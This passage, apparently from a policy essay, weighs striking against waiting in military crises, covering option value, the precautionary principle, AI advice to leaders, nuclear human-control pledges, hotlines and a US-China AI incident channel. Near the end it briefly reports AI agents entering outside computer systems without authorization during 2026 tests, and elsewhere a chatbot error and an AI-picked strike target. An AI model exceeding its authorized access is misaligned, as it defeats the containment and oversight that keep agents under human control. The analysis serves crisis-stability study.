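Dispersing is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is never more than 50 worse than the best. Striking can be 100 worse and waiting 130 worse.

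The leader next looks for futures in which the favoured plan fails. The rival might mistake the dispersal for mobilisation and attack out of fear, causing a loss of 110. Dispersing would then be worse than striking by the same measure. The leader could respond by announcing the movement in advance and dispersing only units that cannot attack. This might reduce the loss to 30 but leave the rest of the army more exposed.

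Lempert and colleagues use computers to run this search across hundreds to millions of scenarios, because people are good at inventing plans but poor at following long chains of consequences. The psychologist Gary Klein, whom they cite, found that mental simulations usually contain no more than three key variables and six steps. Using a computer to look for ways a plan could fail is also safer than using it to produce a single probability of attack. Planners lose some time if they check a failure that turns out not to be real, but they can start a war if they act on a wrong probability.

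Robust plans usually change as information arrives. In a demonstration on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust. They favoured a strategy that set an environmental target but relaxed it if the cost proved too high. They also describe a planning method with three elements that transfer easily to a military crisis. Planners can take actions that shape the future, such as agreeing to give notice of exercises, and actions that hedge, such as dispersing aircraft. They can also watch for signposts that it is time to change course, such as fuel trucks arriving at a rival's launch sites.

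The method has two serious limits. Somebody has to choose which futures to consider and decide what counts as tolerable, and a planner who leaves out the future that matters will have false confidence in the plan. The method also takes far longer than the few minutes a missile warning allows. It is therefore mainly useful in peacetime, when governments decide where to base their forces and what orders to give them.

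### What waiting is worth

Waiting can also let a leader learn more before doing something irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this advantage in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area. A government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. They showed that if better information is on its way, even a government that is not averse to risk should count the loss of that choice against building now. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

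Using the losses in the first table, if the leader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the threat is real, striking now has an expected loss of 36 and never striking has one of 48, so an immediate strike is better. But waiting is better still if a reliable agent will report within a week whether the threat is real and the rival cannot attack before then. The leader can then strike if the threat is real, with a loss of 20, and otherwise do nothing. This reduces the expected loss to 16, which is 20 less than the expected loss from striking now.

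If the rival might attack within the week, the advantage of waiting shrinks. Waiting is still the better choice unless a real attack has more than about a 63 per cent chance of coming before the report. If the attack would cause a loss of 150, that threshold falls to about 19 per cent.

Information is also worth waiting for only if it is accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose the agent is right only 80 per cent of the time. If an attack would cause a loss of 60, a report that the threat is false lowers the probability that the threat is real from 80 to 50 per cent, and the leader calls off the strike. Waiting for the report cuts the expected loss from 36 to 26.4. If an attack would cause a loss of 150, the same report still leaves the probability above the 43 per cent threshold for striking, so the leader will strike whatever the agent says and gains nothing by waiting.

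Delay can also close options. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it was fuelled, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material near Baghdad. But the attack could not be undone, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. Leaders who fear losing an option may overlook how much a rival can still do after a strike.

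### Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's objection

Environmental policy has a rule for such decisions, the precautionary principle. At a United Nations conference in 1992, governments adopted the Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to define when a precautionary rule is reasonable by adapting John Rawls's conditions for minimising the worst possible loss. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and risk outcomes they could not accept if they choose another option. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, since people can imagine almost anything leading to catastrophe.

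Climate policy fits these conditions fairly well. In his 2004 article, Gardiner quotes Thomas Schelling's estimate of the cost of cutting emissions. If the United States permanently gave up 2 per cent of its income, average income would double by 2062 instead of 2060. A country can accept that delay to avoid a possible disaster.

The decision to strike or wait usually fails Gardiner's conditions, because either choice can lead to an outcome the country could not accept. The conditions fit better when a nuclear power considers letting software launch its missiles. If its submarines would survive any attack, automating the launch gains the state only a few minutes and risks an accidental nuclear war. But if an attack could destroy its whole arsenal, keeping people in charge could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, and Gardiner's rule does not settle the choice. The reply *There is no core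 to precaution* rejects his attempt to reduce precaution to a single rule. His conditions are still a useful test of leaders' appeals to the worst case, and most arguments for preventive war would fail it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone. This form requires governments to regulate an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and makes those who want to go ahead prove that it is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that every course carries some risk, so applying this form consistently would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, he includes war among the principle's possible applications. His objection applies to the first table, where neither striking nor waiting is safe.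 The Cato Institute adds that a state that arms against one danger has less money to spend on others.

Sunstein argues that people still feel guided by the principle because they consider only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely those dangers are, and overlook the effects of their own precautions. After a surprise attack, a leader who thinks this way can easily focus on the danger of waiting and miss the danger of a needless war.

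*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) shows that governments applied precautionary reasoning to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American security strategy of 2002 called for action against threats before they had fully formed, even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. Before invading Iraq, the American and British governments also shifted the burden of proof, requiring Saddam Hussein to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction. The paper compares President Bush's warnings about waiting for proof with a remark by the European Union's environment commissioner that someone who smells smoke does not wait for the house to burn down. According to the paper, the political right tends to favour precaution in security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left does the reverse.

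Both sides can claim to be cautious because each treats a different course as the normal one. *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), by the economist John Quiggin, criticised the Iraq war on precautionary grounds. A reader, Will Ambrosini, replied that the verdict depended on which option counted as the status quo and which as an innovation. Quiggin saw the war as a leap into the unknown, but someone who thought Iraq would soon arm terrorists if there was no war could say the same about leaving it alone.

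Sunstein's objection defeats the strong form of the principle but not Gardiner's narrower rule. Sunstein's own remedy, cost-benefit analysis, needs probabilities that leaders lack. Gardiner quotes the philosopher John Broome, who thought that cost-benefit analysis of climate change would be "self-deception" given such large uncertainties. Stern and Wiener propose a more modest remedy, in which officials list all the risks an action would reduce and all those it would create, because measures that reduce the chance of missing an attack generally raise the chance of a needless war. Officials can do this with rough ranges. For Iraq, the list would have included the danger of occupying the country as well as the danger of its suspected weapons.

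### Humility about war

Even a complete list of risks may not capture what leaders most need to think about. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that AI is likely to make leaders worse at this kind of thinking. He starts with two principles from the just war tradition, which concerns when and how people may fight. A state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should avoid limited uses of force that are likely to escalate. Applying either principle seems to require estimating a probability, so software that calculates probabilities looks like an obvious aid.

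Renic concedes to its supporters that leaders have always overestimated their chances of victory, and that some have gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration, which do not affect a machine. His main objection is that there is no common measure of success. Ukraine might define it as recovering Crimea, as recovering the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or as surviving as an independent state. A system could give each outcome a very different probability, but no data can show which one is worth fighting for.

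In Libya in 2011, NATO's victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces was never in doubt, and Renic thinks an AI system would have confirmed this. The country then collapsed, and slave markets later appeared. The strike-or-wait table would have had the right probability of winning but the wrong losses. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and underestimated how many losses their opponents would tolerate.

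He also fears action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. His example is football goalkeepers, who usually dive at a penalty instead of staying still. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues examined 286 penalties and found that goalkeepers stayed in the centre only 6 per cent of the time, even though they saved about a third of the shots when they stayed and far fewer when they dived. Software that keeps presenting targets and options may strengthen this tendency. Renic cites reporting in which Israeli personnel described spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system. He admits that the parallel is imperfect, because choosing targets during a war differs from deciding whether to start one.

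Renic recommends a "tragic sensibility", which means accepting that foresight has limits, that uncertainty is permanent, and that force cannot remedy every injustice. He wants governments to keep enough time in their procedures for officials to weigh legal, political and moral questions. An earlier article, *Tragic reflection, political wisdom, and the future of algorithmic war (2024)*, raises the worry that people who work with AI systems may lose the skill to judge without them.

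Renic's argument rests on historical examples and on experience with other kinds of software. No experiment has shown that AI advice makes leaders think less about the purpose of a war. Readers could also easily mistake humility about prediction for a reason not to act. In 2022 Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. If Ukraine's leaders had trusted those forecasts, they would have had to seek terms at once under the principle of reasonable prospects. Doubt about prediction gave them a reason to fight. Renic cites the case as a failure of foresight, though he thinks it is too early for a final judgement on Ukraine's decisions.

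Psychologists have also found a bias towards doing nothing. In experiments by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), many people were unwilling to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill, even when it would prevent many more deaths than it caused. So Renic's case is strongest as an argument for choices that leave room for error, but it does not show that the mistake is always to use force.

### When restraint invites attack

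The table treats the chance of a real threat as fixed, but a rival may be more likely to attack a government it expects to hesitate. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its naval patrol ship in the South Atlantic, to save money. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The official British inquiry did not blame the government for the invasion but judged the announcement unwise.

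Researchers disagree about how much a reputation for backing down matters. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War and found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's present power and interests, not by its past behaviour. But in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

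Even if they are right, the case against restraint supports only some kinds of firmness. Britain could have kept a ship near the Falklands without attacking anyone. A government can promise to respond to an attack, and station forces to make the promise believable, while still demanding strong evidence before it strikes first. Schelling's reasoning suggests that if a government becomes known for striking on suspicion, its rivals will have more reason to strike first.

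A similar argument favors adopting AI quickly. If a military adopts it slowly, its rival may be able to detect its forces sooner, intercept more of its missiles and replace lost drones faster. The rival may then expect a quick victory. This concern underlies the American strategy of January 2026, in which Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. The argument is sound if AI does give such an advantage.

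The Carnegie Endowment (2025) questions that condition. It argues that organisations adopt such systems hoping for a competitive advantage, but that their assumption that the technology will make them more efficient is dangerous in some fields. It cites Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018 after its pilots struggled against the aircraft's automated controls. A military that fields an unreliable system quickly may weaken its own deterrent, especially if its rival knows about the faults.

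### Caution about force and caution about machines

Renic and the advocates of speed are mostly worried about different decisions. His argument concerns software that advises leaders on whether to use force, and gives little reason to delay software that schedules aircraft repairs or coordinates decoys. The deterrence argument supports better sensors, missile defences and drones. It gives little reason to put a chatbot in a president's crisis meeting, since how a president gets advice is unlikely to deter a rival. A government could therefore be very slow to use force even if it adopted many military uses of AI quickly.

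A military that keeps new machines out of its headquarters can still act hastily. In 1914, before computers existed, several European general staffs pressed their governments to mobilise while diplomacy was still under way.

Caution about adopting AI and caution about firing affect each other. A system that links sensors directly to weapons may leave nobody enough time to question a warning, however cautious leaders intend to be. But if slow adoption left a state's missiles or warning systems easy to destroy, even cautious leaders would have reason to fire on less evidence. The case for rapid adoption is therefore stronger for software that helps forces survive an attack than for software that reduces the time before firing, although a single battle-management system may do both.

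Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies differently to technology. A government that postpones a strike may learn more just by waiting for its agents to report, but it will learn much less about an AI system by leaving it unused, because most of the evidence comes from using it. Small trials in exercises, where a mistake kills nobody, provide that evidence while commanders can still go back to their old methods. Going back becomes harder once they have dismissed the analysts the system replaced or built war plans around the system.

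Evidence from use helps only if people act on it. The Lion Air crash killed 189 people and revealed that one faulty sensor could make the Boeing 737 MAX's software repeatedly push the plane's nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and less than five months later a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after the second crash.

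## Measures that slow decisions in a crisis

A government that mistakes an accident for a nuclear attack may have no chance to correct its error, unlike the regulators who grounded the 737 MAX after a second crash. Leaders can have more time in a crisis only if governments arrange it beforehand. In *The Age of AI* (2021), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher proposed that the major technological powers agree on methods of "maximizing decision time" when tension is high. Gardels writes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that they also want rivals to compare their doctrines and want nuclear states to protect their warning systems against cyberattacks.

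The same book calls for a campaign, backed by the threat of force, to keep AI from anyone who wants it for "unacceptably destructive purposes". This is in tension with the first proposal, because a government that expects an attack on its AI programme will feel that it has less time to decide.

### Six days to choose a blockade

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and called together a group of advisers, whose meetings he secretly taped. On the first day they mostly discussed air strikes, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly destroy the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a blockade that evening.

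Over the next few days, the air strike began to look worse. Planners found that it would take hundreds of sorties, and the air force could not promise to hit every missile. George Ball of the State Department objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor. The advisers also considered how the Soviet Union might retaliate, for example in Berlin. Kennedy settled on a blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later. He could still order an air strike if the blockade failed. In a television interview that December, he said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act within 24 hours.

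An air strike would have been more dangerous than anyone in the room knew. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate, and around 100 short-range nuclear weapons that it could have used against an invasion. The advisers did not learn this in six days of discussion. The extra time helped them think through the facts they had, but it gave them few new ones.

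Historians have good reasons not to credit deliberation alone, since a different president could have listened to the same arguments for just as long and ordered the strike. Sheldon Stern, who studied the tapes, argues in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012) that Kennedy repeatedly held out against his more aggressive advisers, who for much of the crisis included his brother Robert. On 27 October most of them opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, but Kennedy secretly offered that trade the same evening. He also put off retaliating after a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot.

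The delay also depended on secrecy. Moscow did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, and newspapers that had learned part of the story agreed to hold it back. Today a private satellite company could publish such pictures within hours, and a president might face demands for action before the first meeting ended. Waiting also made a strike riskier than it would have been in the first week, because by 27 October American intelligence believed that most or all of the medium-range missiles were ready to fire.

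The crisis is therefore good evidence that leaders can change their first preference when they have time to examine it, but weaker evidence that they will then choose restraint.

### Promises to keep people in control

The measure with the most official support is a promise that a person will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is meant to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Governments have made several versions of this promise, which differ in how much they cover.

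| Commitment | What people must control | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | France, Britain, United States |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | The same | About 60 countries, without China |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China |
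| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military action | United States, China, by the American account |

Because the first two include the word "informing", people would also have to stay in control of early-warning software, which informs nuclear decisions. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision itself and leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in nuclear command. Russia joined none of the four.

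Even the narrow Biden-Xi statement took a year of "grinding diplomacy" before Xi agreed to it, according to CNAS (2026). China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but no further discussions had followed by May 2026. American law supports the same principle as the Biden-Xi statement. The defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, AI Frontiers notes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) treats the Biden-Xi statement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

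Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments accept this account, the understanding extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a major action, and the Chinese version is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi as saying that the two sides should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

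The wider diplomatic texts have less bearing on decisions in a crisis. At a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action, which is nonbinding. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration of the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI and its effects on international security. Such a process can give officials a shared vocabulary, but it cannot slow a launch. Erskine and Miller see a blind spot in the talks on international regulation. They complain more generally that scholars and policymakers focus on AI that selects targets during a war and neglect AI that could influence the decision to start one.

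No government can easily check whether another is keeping a pledge to keep humans in control of its weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can remove a program's need for an officer's approval. There is still some reason to expect compliance, because leaders rarely want to give up authority. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) argues that commanders have good reason to adopt safeguards that ensure forces obey only genuine orders, because these protect their control. They tend to resist safeguards that check the orders themselves, such as requiring a second person to agree. The human-control pledge also protects a president's authority, which makes it easy to keep, but it would not stop a president who ordered a strike in error.

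### Whether the person can do the job

A person who must approve a machine's recommendations may have neither the time nor the knowledge to challenge them. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. If a system recommends 30 targets an hour and a proper check of each takes 10 minutes, one officer can check six and has to accept or reject the other 24 largely on trust. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine, argues that armies keep safeguards such as human approval in name after the conditions that made them meaningful have gone.

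In the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school, allegedly because of out-of-date data. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that an AI algorithm reportedly picked the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. If those reports are right, the strike would have satisfied a rule that required only a person's approval.

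In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai tried to make the idea more exact, with proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants both countries to adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the phrase for a different degree of autonomy.

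A useful definition of human control would include something officials can measure. A government could slip false warnings into exercises and count how many its officers reject. If they rejected only one in ten, requiring their approval would add little protection, whatever the rules said. The rival would not see the results, so the test would be more useful for improving control than for demonstrating it to the rival.

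Neither government had publicly endorsed the September proposals when they appeared. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the dialogue with five years of groundwork for the earlier Biden-Xi statement. Brookings is judging its own project, but the sequence of events makes the claim plausible.

### Confirming a warning

A rule requiring confirmation from a second, independent source is meant to stop leaders from acting on one faulty system. Petrov looked for such confirmation from the radars in 1983, and American officers had done the same four years earlier. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within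 minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board.

The check worked because the people at those stations were reading separate instruments. If an AI program merges satellite and radar data into one assessment for everyone, an officer who telephones a radar station may reach someone looking at the same mistaken assessment. Militaries that adopt such programs would therefore be wise to keep some crews on the original readings. The 1979 case also shows that anyone who tests officers with false alarms must keep the test data out of the live system.

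If leaders require alarms from two sensors before they launch, an enemy can disable one sensor before it attacks so that they never get the second alarm. Leaders therefore need to know whether a silent radar is still working, and they need a plan in case it has failed. Planning to launch in that case means a broken radar could start a war, while planning to wait requires forces that can survive an attack in the meantime.

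### Forces that can wait

Leaders have less reason to hurry if their weapons will survive an attack. Britain, for example, always keeps one missile submarine at sea, and since 1998 the submarine on patrol has been at several days' notice to fire. A prime minister warned of an attack would gain little by launching before the missiles landed, and so would have time to find out whether the warning was false.

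Basing nuclear weapons on submarines keeps a government from launching on a doubtful warning because it fears losing its arsenal. This fails if an enemy learns to find the submarines, or if the government merely believes the enemy has. Submarines are also expensive, and poorer states may depend on trucks and fixed launchers. Dispersing the trucks in a crisis protects them but can look like preparation for an attack.

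Some specialists propose storing warheads away from their missiles so that nobody could launch within minutes. This works well in calm periods, but in a crisis each side may start to put its warheads back. The side that finishes first then has a temporary advantage and a reason to use it. A government can reduce this danger by keeping a few submarines armed at all times.

Automation may occasionally help leaders wait. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often called the Dead Hand. Once leaders had switched it on, it monitored for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, officers in a bunker could order retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it made the country safer, because a leader who trusted it did not have to launch on an uncertain warning. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American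 officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Yarynich's argument is sound only if the system identifies nuclear explosions correctly. The officers in the bunker were there partly to prevent a launch if it mistook an earthquake and a broken cable for an attack.

### Checking intelligence that AI helped to write

In 2026, a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. An obvious remedy is to label reports that contain AI's conclusions. Labels would prompt commanders to ask more questions, but they would lose their effect once nearly every report carried one. A stronger rule would require an analyst to trace each important claim to its original source before anyone could use the report to justify force. A second analyst, who had not seen the chatbot's answer, would then read that source.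 This would slow a decision that rests on a single invented fact.

It also makes better use of reviewers' time. In the earlier example, an agency wrote 10,000 reports a year with AI, reviewers could check only 2,000 of them, and about 82 of the 100 serious mistakes reached commanders. Suppose that 500 of the reports could lead directly to the use of force, and that reviewers check those first. At the same error rate, five of the 500 contain serious mistakes, and reviewers catch nine in ten. About 82 mistakes still reach commanders each year, but on average only one every two years is in a report that could lead directly to the use of force.

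The weak point is how the 500 are chosen. A note about a ship's cargo may look routine until a commander wants to stop the ship, so the check has to apply whenever somebody proposes to act on a report, however it was first labelled. Commanders in a hurry will also ask for exemptions. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the same congressional hearing as Mysyshyn, asked whether anyone could audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. Such an audit would at least show how often an exemption had led to a mistake.

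Rules also need staff. In its coverage of that hearing, Military Times recalled the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing harm to civilians. Although the plan was still official policy, an inspector general's review found in May 2026 that the programme had lost people, funding for its data platform had ended and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

### Hotlines and the US-China channel

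During the Cuban crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in full. The next year the two countries set up a direct teletype link. The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. An American carrier sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flight for an American intervention in the Arab-Israeli war.

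Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson's officials responded by moving the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A hotline can therefore prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but leaders can use it to send ultimatums just as quickly.

A hotline also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023 Chinese officials did not take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A new telephone line would not change that. Duty officers would need standing permission to say that an incident was unintended or still under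 investigation.

China and the United States have nevertheless decided to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate communication channel. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no date for the channel to open. It did not explain which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

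The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before their release. He still described the channel as one the two governments were establishing. By the time of the Shenzhen summit, they had agreed on the channel's purpose, but there was little public evidence that anyone could yet send a warning through it.

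Experts disagree about what should trigger a notice. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more notices, many of them trivial, while Chan's would exclude a quiet intrusion into a military network, which could alarm the network's owner even if it did no damage. Sisson wants the leaders of both countries to learn quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command.

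A channel can also make matters worse when no message arrives. Suppose a government finds an intruder in its network and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival sent it deliberately. It expects the rival to send a notice after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, because a notice helps the victim repair the damage. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to about 16 per cent if a notice arrives and rises to about 87 per cent if none does. An accident that the rival has not yet noticed, or that its officials are still discussing, would therefore look more like an attack than it would without a channel.

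Triolo's first condition is therefore important. He argues that each government needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents, since a government cannot warn its rival about incidents its own companies have not reported to it. The two governments could also agree to read nothing into silence during the first day. That would remove the false suspicion but also some of the pressure to report quickly.

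### Keeping automated attacks away from nuclear command

A cyberattack on the computers and radio links that carry nuclear orders could look like the opening of a first strike. Leaders under attack might have only minutes to decide whether it was deliberate, while gradually losing their ability to give orders. Sisson proposes that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command, and protection for energy, finance and health care.

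Their rule would prevent a government from handing these attacks to software that might exceed its instructions. Both governments could accept it without giving up any attack that their leaders would want to order. But the rule governs who may authorize an attack, so it cannot stop an intrusion that nobody ordered. It would not have stopped the AI agents that entered outside systems without authorization during tests in 2026. Preventing such intrusions depends on containment, meaning technical limits on what an agent can reach during training or testing.

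A second difficulty is that militaries often use the same satellites and networks for nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that an attacker trying only to disrupt a conventional campaign could accidentally damage the nuclear warning system. The agreement would work better if each side told the other which systems it must not touch, but that list would also show an attacker what to target. Separating the two kinds of network would solve the problem but cost more.

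Nobody can verify compliance with such an agreement in advance either, because a state planning a cyberattack hides its tools. The agreement might still influence behaviour if officials on both sides knew that a breach could look like the start of a nuclear war. Jiang also worries that two countries' automated cyber defences could escalate against each other too quickly for people to intervene. A limit on attacks would not cover such an exchange unless it also applied to automatic responses that reach into the other country's networks.

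### When delay helps the attacker

All of these measures could make a surprise attack more attractive to a rival that knows a government will wait. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance that a government starts a war by mistake is 2 per cent and the chance that its rival attacks is 1 per cent. A rule that requires independent confirmation and human review cuts the chance of a mistaken war to 0.5 per cent. If the rival then becomes twice as likely to attack, the total risk still falls, from 3 to 2.5 per cent. The rule increases the total risk only if it raises the chance of an attack above 2.5 per cent. Nobody has good estimates for these numbers, but an opponent of the rule has to argue that the rival's decision depends heavily on a few minutes or hours of delay.

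Delay sometimes leads to deaths. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders finally accepted that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike the Syrian air force first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, partly because she feared that the United States would not help a country that had started the war. The Arab armies attacked that afternoon, and Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days. The following week, American aircraft began delivering large quantities of weapons to Israel.

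Meir had reliable warning by then, so more checking would not have changed her view of the threat. She let the enemy strike first in exchange for an ally's support, which she could do because Israel's army was strong enough to survive the attack. A government whose forces were likely to be destroyed in the first hour would have found the same choice much harder.
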